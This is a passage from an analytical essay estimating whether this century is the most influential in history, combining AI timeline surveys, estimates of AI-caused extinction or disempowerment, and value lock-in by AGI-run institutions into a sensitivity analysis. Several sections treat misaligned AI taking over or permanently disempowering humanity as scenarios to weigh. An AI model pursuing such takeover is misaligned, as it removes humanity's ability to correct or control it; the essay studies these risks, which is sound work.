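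Shulman gave a reason to doubt the second part. He thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present for an altruist to reduce long-run risks, because hardly anyone was working on them. Some of the relevant knowledge also existed by then. Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers had discussed the possibility of AGI and global disaster, and scientists were already worried about germ warfare. MacAskill had written that even a few decades ago an altruist wouldn't have thought of these risks, but he conceded that this was too strong and probably wrong. Still, he wasn't sure he would have picked AI in the 1950s. He could have chosen something that turned out to matter less, as the futurists who focused on nanotechnology in the 1980s may have done. If Shulman is right, lock-in could happen this century and the twentieth century could still be the most influential.

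The hinge share would also be low if nobody could steer the outcome. MacAskill imagined a world in which people can never affect the very long run. The most influential time would then be when people are best at turning resources into short-term benefits, presumably far in the future.

### Karnofsky's chain

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post from August 2021, gave a chain of probabilities that resembles the first line of the formula:

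1. There is about a 2/3 chance that, by 2100, AI will be able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put this at about 50% by 2060 and more than 10% by 2036.
2. If that happens, there is at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them will soon stop being the main force in world events. Digital people or misaligned AI might take over that role, for example.
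3. If that happens too, there is at least a 50% chance that whatever is then the main force will be able to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation that lasts for billions of years.

Multiplying the probabilities of the first two steps gives 33%, and multiplying all three gives 17%. Karnofsky puts the probability that this is the "most important century", in one sense or another, at 15% to 30%. He doesn't show the multiplication, but his two senses of the phrase correspond to the second and third steps. *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* (Karnofsky, 2021) connects the stronger sense with "locked in" values that could last for billions of years.

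His chain has no hinge share, so his 15% to 30% isn't an estimate of MacAskill's hypothesis. With a hinge share of 0.5, the 17% becomes 8.3%. The third step also covers only whether the new power *could* create a stable civilisation, but a lock-in probability has to allow for the chance that it never does.

### How much proof does a forecast need?

Karnofsky wrote the post to answer people who find forecasts like his too wild to believe. He thinks this reaction usually comes from a simple way of looking at a claim that makes the claim seem very unlikely. If a founder says their startup will be the next Google, you think of all the other founders who said the same. The simple view gives you a prior, and then you can ask what makes this case different.

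He applied the same approach to his own claim. Depending on what counts as human, our species has existed for between 50,000 and about 5 million years. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, which gives a prior between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as he thinks it might, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

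Like Shlegeris, he replied that anyone who expects such a long future should already think that we live extremely early in it. The human population was also very small for most of the past and had little technology to build on, yet civilisation got from its beginnings to digital computers in about 10,000 years. So he thought it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give this a 10% chance within the next 100. Either assumption gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important for that launch. This is the bottom of MacAskill's range, and the second calculation, 10% divided among 100 centuries, also fits MacAskill's growth argument.

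Karnofsky acknowledged that 1 in 1,000 was still about 100 times too low for his claim. Raising that probability to between 15% and 30% requires a Bayes factor of 176 to 428.

He then turned to the arrival of AI, where the gap is much smaller. Davidson's central estimate is a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Moving from 20% to Karnofsky's 2/3 requires a Bayes factor of 8, or 38 if you start from Davidson's low estimate of 5%. Davidson's figures are for AGI, and transformative AI could arrive without it. Even with no further evidence, multiplying 20% for AI, 30% for lock-in and a hinge share of 0.5 gives 3%, three times the top of MacAskill's range.

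This makes a good case that a forecast of AI this century doesn't need extraordinary evidence. It doesn't help with the second and third steps, each of which Karnofsky puts at 50% or more. Those steps have no record of earlier attempts to count.

### Growth as a clock

The commenter who wanted MacAskill to give growth more weight also had a reason to expect something like transformative AI fairly soon. The commenter thought that reasoning of the form "a hundred years is a tiny part of history, so not much will happen in the next hundred" had a very bad record whenever the period was long enough for a lot of growth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has made similar arguments, but the surviving thread doesn't show who wrote this one.

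In the commenter's most conservative model, growth is stable except for the agricultural and industrial revolutions, each of which made growth more than ten times faster. Output grew by about two orders of magnitude between them. At 2.3% a year, the economy grows tenfold, or one order of magnitude, in a century, so by this measure the next hundred years would be about half as long as the gap between the revolutions. If the growth rate never doubled in that time, output would have grown by far more than it ever had without a significant acceleration.

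Two revolutions in seven or eight orders of magnitude of growth is about one for every four, which implies a chance of roughly 23% that the next order of magnitude brings another. Two events are far too few to give a reliable rate, but the result agrees with the commenter's judgement that the chance was certainly above 10%. The argument does not require the next revolution to come from AI.

Karnofsky cites a model that extends the long acceleration of the world economy and projects explosive growth (more than 30% a year) at some point between 2043 and 2065. The model is a poor fit for changes as sudden as the industrial revolution. It also depends on people as an input to production, and people have had fewer children as they have become richer. This could delay the acceleration unless robots replace workers. Growth has been fairly steady for about 200 years, which Karnofsky said made him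 especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. He used the model only to argue that an acceleration this century wouldn't be a strange break with the past.

### Forecasts can share the bias

MacAskill gives reasons to suspect bias in people who think they live at the most influential time. Those reasons also apply to people who forecast AI, so their forecasts can't show that the suspicion is mistaken.

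The bias could affect all three inputs at once. If the forecaster in the example has overestimated each by a factor of two, the correct figures are 20%, 15% and 0.25, and the first line falls from 6% to 0.75%, which is back inside MacAskill's range.

Distrust of the AI forecast alone has to be much stronger to have that effect. To bring the first line down to 1%, you would have to cut the 40% to 6.7%. Suppose the forecast is either sound or worthless, and that transformative AI has no chance of arriving this century if the forecast is worthless. You would then have to give the forecast only a one in six chance of being sound. If you fall back on Davidson's 20% instead of zero, the first line can't drop below 3%, however little you trust the forecast. Davidson's method ignores the latest AI systems, so it is less exposed to excitement about them, though he still had to choose its inputs by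 judgement. His report and the others that Karnofsky relied on also aren't fully independent of the view they support, because Open Philanthropy published them while Karnofsky was its co-chief executive, as he disclosed.

Past excitement about AI provides little direct evidence that forecasts of human-level AI are biased. Karnofsky cites a review of old forecasts which found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which were narrow commercial programs. On this account, there was only one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, and one false alarm is little evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

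Another participant in the comments under the 2019 post extended the comparison further back, to religious movements that expected the world to be transformed. Wikipedia's page on millenarianism lists belief in an AI intelligence explosion among such movements. The participant thought that MacAskill's suspicion depended largely on whether people expect an AI boom for the same reasons that they joined those movements, and on how common such beliefs were in the past. The idea of steady, let alone accelerating, progress is fairly new, and it spread at about the same time as noticeable progress. If most people in earlier centuries expected stagnation or endless cycles, false alarms about a permanent change may be rarer than MacAskill's list of momentous periods suggests, though nobody in the thread had figures on how common they were.

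Karnofsky also objected to the suspicion itself. Somebody presumably has to live in the most important century, and he distrusts any reasoning that would reliably lead those people to conclude that they don't, unless they had overwhelming evidence. This is a fair warning about the harm the suspicion could do. But a rule of always answering "not this century" would be right in every century except one. Its failure in that one shows that even a low probability may be worth acting on, not that the probabilities are too low.

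The bias is probably a bigger problem for the lock-in probability than for the forecast of AI. People can check an AI forecast each year against what AI systems do and correct it, but they have almost no such feedback for correcting the lock-in probability.

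## What probabilities have been given for transformative AI by 2050 and for lock-in?

Recent forecasts of the chance of something like transformative AI by 2050 range from just over 20% to more than 75%. Much of the spread comes from differences in how the questions are worded, and the forecasts vary less for the century as a whole.

There are far fewer estimates for lock-in than for transformative AI. Many people have estimated the chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity, but the large surveys don't include a question about how likely it is that someone will use AI to fix in place the values that govern the future. That probability has to be estimated from those given for related events.

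### Forecasts of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting world events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

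The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying gives the chance by each date:

- by 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%

These products combine medians from two questions, so they may differ from the median expert's probability for the combined event. Suppose one expert answers 80% and 90%, another 95% and 50%, and a third 50% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the experts' own products are 72%, 47.5% and 10%, with a median of 47.5%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact answer if the experts who think AGI is more likely also expect it sooner. That is probably roughly true of the panel, so 40% is a fair estimate of its view. The superforecasters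 also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their combined probability is slightly higher.

AI researchers at large give earlier dates, at least when the question is about tasks. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, is the fourth round of a survey that began in 2016. The researchers answered in December 2024. They gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, a 50% chance by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 50% year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The wait until that year fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 one.

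When asked instead when every *occupation* could be automated, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later than their answer about tasks. The two answers make little sense together if taken literally, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could also do every job. People may picture software when they read "task" and a nurse or a plumber when they read "occupation". Quoting only the 2042 date means relying on the wording that gave the earlier answer.

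AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* merges the two kinds of answer and recommends quoting two points on the resulting distribution instead of a single median year. In that distribution, researchers give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The analysis predates the latest results, so updating it would probably move both dates forward.

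Two older estimates shaped much of the debate about this century. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, compared the computing power needed to train a transformative system with several biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In a 2022 update she moved it to about 2040 and gave a 60% chance by 2050. Karnofsky drew on her report for his 2021 estimates, and linear interpolation between his figures for 2036 and 2060 gives a chance of about a third by 2050.

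| Forecast | Event | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | about 40% | 80% |
| AI Impacts, tasks, 2024 answers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | over 50% | |
| AI Impacts, occupations, 2024 answers | Machines can do every occupation | under 50% | just over 50% |
| AI Impacts, merged answers | Either of the two above | just over 20% | just under 80% |
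| Metaculus, as MacAskill cited it in 2025 | AGI, on one definition | at least 77% | 90% |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 60% | |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI can automate the work behind scientific progress | about a third | about two thirds |

Estimates for 2050 range from just over 20% to at least 77%, while three of the five estimates for 2100 lie between just under 80% and 90%. The forecasters disagree far more about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2050 than about whether it will arrive this century, and only whether it will arrive this century matters directly for the hinge hypothesis. The Forecasting Research Institute panel places half of its probability for the century after 2050, so using its 2050 figure instead would halve the estimate.

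### What each definition does to the number

None of the surveys includes a direct question about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The closest is another question in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, about where AI will rank in 2040 on a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and Level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10.

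The panel gives a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, and the chance by 2050 should be higher. The 35% is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the same experts' answers. Some of the difference arises because the 35% is a mean, which a few very confident people can pull up. The two answers are also compatible, because AI could transform the world without beating the best tenth of professionals in every desk job, and a majority of a panel may take years to agree that it has met that standard.

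The estimate depends heavily on what counts as transformative. Experts put another 35% on Level 8, a change as large as the one electricity made, and including it doubles the chance by 2040 to 70%. The industrial revolution presumably falls between electricity, which was one of its later products, and agriculture.

HLMI differs from transformative AI in ways that bias the figure in both directions. AI could transform the world before it can do "every task", so forecasts of HLMI should be too low. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks when HLMI will be feasible, not when it will be used, and tells respondents to assume that no major disruption interrupts science. The forecasts are therefore too high, because they leave out the time between feasibility and use, and any delay from a war or a long halt to AI development.

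The delay between feasibility and transformation could be long. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round of the survey, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would be thirty years after. If HLMI arrives in 2042, linear interpolation between those points gives only about a one in three chance of a dramatic speed-up by 2050. The 2016 survey predates modern language models, and its respondents may have been imagining a slower kind of progress, but it is one of the few attempts to quantify this delay.

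At the other extreme, some definitions are so easy to meet that AI can satisfy them without changing the world much. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. About two thirds therefore thought that AGI already exists or will by about 2031. More than half thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. But if AGI in this sense already exists, it has arrived without a new industrial revolution, so the poll can't be read as a forecast of transformative AI. Its percentages are also shares of respondents, not probabilities.

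Forecasts of an "automated coder" raise the same difficulty. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses this term for AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. Such a system might well speed up the arrival of transformative AI, but it could exist while most of the economy carried on as before. A forecast of transformative AI based on this milestone therefore also needs an estimate of the time between the two.

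### Who answers, and how well they have done

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about AI progress. Portfolio describes a bias that probably runs the other way. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues to its survey, but the companies building the most advanced systems now publish less there, so their employees are probably underrepresented. Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations led to a response.

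Some evidence also suggests that the experts' forecasts are too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI on software tasks of different lengths. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, which was more than four fifths of the expected increase. One jump in software is weak evidence about progress in work such as nursing or plumbing, but the panel's expectations of AI have also risen. Over nine months, experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

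For transformative AI by 2050, 50% seems a reasonable central figure, with a range from 25% to 75%. This central figure is somewhat higher than the panel's 40% for AGI, partly because the panel gives a 35% chance of an impact on the scale of agriculture by 2040. The low end of the range is close to the merged AI Impacts answers, and the high end is close to the Metaculus forecast. For the whole century, 80% is a better central figure, with a range from 50% to 90%. These ranges are judgements about how to read the surveys, and no forecaster published them in this form.

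### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. He started from what he took to be the overall expert view, a chance of about 1 in 2 that AI will outperform people at almost every task within the century. Dividing 1 in 10 by 1 in 2 gives a 20% chance of catastrophe *if* such AI arrives, which is the figure needed to estimate the probability of lock-in. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord found that some developments in AI since the book had raised the risk and others had lowered it.

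AI researchers as a group now give a similar number. Portfolio reports that in the latest AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median had been 5% a year earlier.

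A median that doubles in a year may not reflect a large change of mind, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 5% and 10% are neighbouring choices. The wording also affects the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey asks about extinction in more than one way, and in 2023 one version had a median of 10% while the others had 5%. The 10% version asked only about catastrophes caused by people losing control of AI, so its median should have been lower than the others.

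These answers allow for the chance that advanced AI never arrives. Dividing them by an 80% chance of arrival gives estimates conditional on arrival, with a median of 12.5% instead of 10% and a mean of 23%. The median researcher in the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, when asked to assume that HLMI arrives, put 5% on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction.

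Forecasters outside the field have tended to give lower estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was near 3%. That figure excludes disempowerment, so it isn't directly comparable with the researchers' 10%.

The institute's newer figures concern mass death. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years:

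| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical work, so that row is close to an estimate conditional on transformative AI arriving very early. It doesn't measure lock-in, because the survivors of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity could rebuild much as before, and an AI system or a dictator could take permanent control without killing that many people.

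The slow row also includes advanced AI. The institute describes AI in that scenario as merely a capable assistant, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) examines the detailed scenario shown to panelists in an earlier wave and concludes that even the slow version has something close to AGI by the end of 2030. If that is right, the 2% already includes some of the risk from advanced AI, and the fivefold gap between the rows understates how much risk AI adds.

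Individual researchers have given much higher numbers, especially since September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, though the cited statement gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These three figures can't be averaged, because they cover different periods and Williams's depends on a condition the others don't share. People who speak up during a controversy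 are also unlikely to be representative of their colleagues.

Researchers in a wider sample disagreed strongly. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely it is that before 2050 AI will cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the chance between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number. In the Cybernews poll, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten researchers put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or higher.

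Language models' estimates are much closer together. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the question and got a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from text that people wrote, very likely including text about the surveys, so their agreement with the human median is only weak evidence that 10% is right.

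Some widely reported figures for "catastrophe" have almost no bearing on the long-run future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and they judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changes. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. The experts' figure for concentration of power, 18% according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, covers harms of that size, not lock-in under a regime that nobody can ever remove.

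### Lock-in of values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* is the most careful argument that AI could fix values for a very long time. It makes three main claims about what would be possible with AGI:

1. People could preserve detailed specifications of many different values or goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions out of AGI systems that would very probably go on pursuing those values faithfully until something outside stopped them.
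3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Someone can accept all three claims and still think lock-in very unlikely, because "very probably" in the third claim describes only how well the institution would work if somebody built it. To build it, the great powers would have to agree, or one of them would have to defeat the rest. Whoever built it would also have to want something permanent, when leaving room to change course might suit them better.

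MacAskill's 2025 work goes some way towards showing that lock-in is likely, rather than only possible. The AGI-enforced constitution in *Persistent Path-Dependence* is one of several ways that choices made this century could last, and settling space is another. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If they are right, people would have to make decisions about such institutions quickly, perhaps before they understood them. This is a reason to give lock-in more than a negligible probability, but it doesn't determine whether that probability should be 10% or 50%.

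The closest thing to a published probability of lock-in comes from Karnofsky's chain. He gives each of its last two steps a probability of at least 50%, which implies at least a 25% chance that AI able to automate scientific progress leads to a power that could make a civilisation stable for billions of years. This figure includes takeovers by misaligned AI, so adding it to the catastrophe estimates would count those cases twice. If the new power had a 50% chance of using its ability, the chance of lock-in would be at least 12.5%.

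Surveys of political change are a poor substitute for direct estimates of lock-in. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute panel gives roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. More governments that might want to stay in power forever would then have AI. But countries have become authoritarian and later stopped being so many times, and a dictatorship counts as lock-in only if AI removes the ways dictatorships usually end.

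The chances of the two kinds of lock-in also partly offset each other. A regime that wants AGI to enforce its constitution for a million years needs AGI that reliably keeps the goals it was given. If nobody learns to build such AI, deliberate lock-in becomes harder, but a takeover by misaligned AI becomes more likely. If doing so turns out to be easy, the risk of a takeover falls, but whoever controls the AI can lock in whatever they like. Good news about alignment therefore doesn't lower the probability of lock-in as much as it lowers the risk of extinction.

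### A range for the calculation

Extinction and permanent disempowerment count as lock-in on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, so the lock-in probability has two parts. Let c be the chance of such a catastrophe, given transformative AI, and v the chance that values get locked in some other way if no catastrophe happens:

lock-in probability = c + (1 − c) × v

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
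| Extinction or disempowerment (c) | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Other lock-in, if neither happens (v) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Lock-in probability | 10% | 32% | 60% |

The values of c have some support. The low value matches the 2016 survey and is near the tournament's 3%. The central value lies between the median and the mean of the latest AI Impacts survey, after adjusting for the chance of arrival. The high value is Ord's. The values of v are guesses. The central value of 20% is based on the assumption that lock-in is feasible but that most paths to it fail because those in power disagree, prefer to keep their options open, or move too slowly. Someone who thinks that a single group will almost certainly gain control of AI and want to keep it should set v well above 50%.

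Rounding gives a central estimate of 30%, with a range from 10% to 60%. Using Irving's 50% for c and 50% for v gives 75%, which is above that range. Readers who prefer to keep extinction separate can use the second term alone, which is 17% in the central case.

The chance of lock-in probably also depends on when AI arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. If so, 30% is an average over early and late arrivals, and the figure should be higher for AI that arrives in the 2030s than for AI that arrives in the 2080s.

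## Which input changes the answer most?

For anyone who starts from a prior, the prior changes the answer most. Going from MacAskill's 1 in a million to Ord's 1 in 20 multiplies the result by as much as 50,000, while going from a 40% chance of transformative AI this century to certainty multiplies it by at most 2.5. An estimate built case by case from an AI forecast doesn't need a prior over centuries. It depends most on the lock-in probability and the hinge share, and least on the forecast itself.

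The sensitivity tables below are new calculations that neither philosopher published. The first table uses their published priors, and the second uses round, illustrative numbers.

### Priors against evidence

Each cell gives the posterior for one prior and one Bayes factor. The factors come from *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which gives 3 for a single well-run trial, 100 for "decisive" evidence, and 10,000 for the evidence needed to raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to a posterior of about 10%.

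| Prior | Factor of 3 | Factor of 100 | Factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.15% | 4.8% | 83% |
| 1 in 40 | 7.1% | 72% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 20 | 13.6% | 84% | 99.8% |

The prior matters most when the evidence is weak. The result grows about 45,000 times down the first column but only about 100 times down the last, because a probability can't exceed 1. Someone who starts from 1 in 100,000 ends far below 10% whether the arguments for lock-in are worth a factor of 3 or of 100. Starting from 1 in 20, the same factors give 13.6% and 84%, so two people who share Ord's prior have much more reason to argue about the evidence.

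The bottom three rows aren't directly comparable with the top two, because Ord's priors are for a decisive event rather than for the most influential century. If such an event has a 50% chance of making its century the most influential, the 13.6% becomes 6.8%, the 4.8% becomes 2.4% and the 84% becomes 42%. The largest factors also make little sense in the rows for 1 in 40 and 1 in 20, because those priors already partly account for how early we live.

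The answer also depends on how the claim is worded. MacAskill considered the weaker claim that this is one of the ten most influential times, which has ten times the prior probability and which he thought was perhaps more than ten times less fishy. With a factor of 100, a prior of 1 in 10,000 gives 1% instead of 0.1%. This change in wording moves the answer more than raising the AI forecast from 40% to any higher figure could.

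In his 2020 paper, MacAskill called Ord's proposal a "red herring". He wanted to treat the reasons for favouring early people as arguments rather than build them into the fundamental prior. Getting from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20 takes a Bayes factor of about 5,300, so Ord in effect assigns that factor to our place in history. MacAskill's 0.1% to 1% implies a Bayes factor of 100 to 1,010 for all his general facts together.

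By this comparison, Ord's and MacAskill's estimates are much closer than their priors suggest. Multiplying Ord's 5% by a 50% chance that the event makes its century the most influential gives 2.5%, which is 2.5 to 25 times MacAskill's figure after he accounts for the general facts. The real gap is probably wider, since Ord's number leaves out fast growth and life on a single planet.

One reason to favour early people is that they have more lives left to affect, since people can influence the future but not the past. But MacAskill points out that the first person who ever lives has only twice as many lives ahead of her as the median person. A factor of two makes little difference to a prior of 1 in 100,000.

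### One input at a time

The case formula behaves quite differently. Its main line multiplies the chance of transformative AI this century by the lock-in probability and the hinge share. In the example, this gives 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6%. The table changes one of these three numbers and keeps the other two fixed.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
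| Chance of AI this century | 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.9 | 13.5% | 9 |
| Lock-in probability | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.5 | 10% | 50 |
| Hinge share | 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.9 | 10.8% | 9 |

The lock-in probability changes the answer most, largely because its range goes down to 1%. This kind of test always favours the input with the widest range, so the ranges need some justification.

For AI this century, 50% to 90% is a reasonable reading of the surveys, and the result at the top of that range is only 1.8 times the result at the bottom. For lock-in, a range of 10% to 60% gives a ratio of 6. Nobody has surveyed the hinge share, so a range much narrower than 0.1 to 0.9 would be hard to justify, and that range gives a ratio of 9. These ratios don't depend on the values of the other inputs, because the formula multiplies the inputs together.

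The hinge share accounts for 58% of the uncertainty, lock-in for 38%, and the AI forecast for 4%. These are shares of the variance of the logarithm, a suitable measure because the inputs are multiplied together. They assume that the inputs are independent and that the three ranges are equally likely to contain the truth. The exact shares depend on those assumptions, but only a much more sceptical view of AI would bring the forecast's share close to the other two.

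The result is proportional to the forecast, so even certainty that AI will arrive raises it only from 6% to 15%. If someone's forecast is already 80%, their estimate starts at 12% and can rise only to 15%. The forecast matters even less if this century could also be the hinge without AI. For example, if the chance of a hinge is 10% without AI, because of nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and 1% if AI arrives without lock-in, the total is 12.3%, and certainty that AI will arrive raises it to 15.7%.

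Lowering the AI forecast can change the estimate by a larger factor than raising it. Cutting the forecast to 4% reduces the estimate from 6% to 0.6%, and a lower forecast would reduce it further. A sceptic about AI can therefore reject this argument for the hinge hypothesis, but even a very high forecast isn't enough on its own to establish the hypothesis.

The inputs may also depend on each other. Someone might put the lock-in probability at 0.9 because they think competition between companies and states makes lock-in unstoppable. That person should probably also lower the hinge share, since people have little influence over an event that nobody can stop or steer. With a hinge share of 0.2, the result is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 7.2%, hardly more than before.

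### What sets the hinge share

The hinge share depends on how our century compares with earlier and later ones.

In the comments on his 2019 post, MacAskill said that a unit of resources has more influence when there are more pivotal moments people can affect, when those moments are more pivotal, and when people better understand what would help. It has less influence when the population is larger, when others already spend more on the long-run future, and when an earlier event is more likely to have settled the outcome. If there are no pivotal moments people can affect, or people have no understanding of what would help, influence is zero, however small the population.

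Carl Shulman, whose comment prompted the list, thought that population and pre-emption "intensely favor earlier eras". As population grows, each unit of resources becomes a smaller share of the whole, and a lock-in leaves later people little to decide. He had also pointed MacAskill to a passage by C. S. Lewis about a single age that gains the power to make its descendants whatever it pleases. Lewis called that age "the real master of the human species" and thought the last people would have the least power. For the sake of argument, he placed that age in the hundredth century.

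A lock-in this century would rule out most later periods as the most influential, but perhaps not all. One of MacAskill's candidates for a future hinge is the time when people start to settle other solar systems. Most decision-makers then might not care about payoffs so far away, so anyone who did could gain influence with few resources. He compared this to the Louisiana Purchase, in which the United States paid about $250 million in today's money for what is now 23.3% of its territory. The start of space settlement could still be very influential if this century settled the world's values but not who owns other solar systems.

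Shulman objected to another candidate for the most influential time, the settlement of other galaxies. If lock-in were about as plausible then as during the settlement of the solar system, but the population were billions of times larger, a unit of resources would have far less influence. He said the later period didn't seem to be an option at all. MacAskill thought this was too strong. People might be no better than a "dart-throwing chimp" at shaping the distant future until they have computers the size of solar systems, in which case the population would be enormous at the most influential time. The reply was that this is possible, as it is possible for a random lottery ticket to win, but that the possibility isn't a reason to expect it. This seems right, and it leaves later centuries with a small share of the probability.

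Another participant doubted that population has such a simple effect. If every generation were a tenth of its actual size, each person would control ten times the share of resources but could affect only a tenth as many people. These two effects cancel, so the relevant factor is how small the present population is compared with the future one. A population that shrank by 20% every century wouldn't necessarily make later generations more influential.

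In the 2020 paper, MacAskill does not count pre-emption as part of influence. He instead includes the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in in the discount rate of Philip Trammell's model of when philanthropists should spend. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* objects that the paper barely mentions this model elsewhere, so classifying the risk this way is a poor reason not to discuss it.

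Whether you include pre-emption affects the ranking. Suppose a later century would have twice our influence if the future were still open by then, but there is a 10% chance that it will be. That century ranks above ours if you ignore pre-emption, but has a fifth of our influence if you include it. Either approach works as long as you don't discount the later century for pre-emption twice.

### Crowding and knowledge

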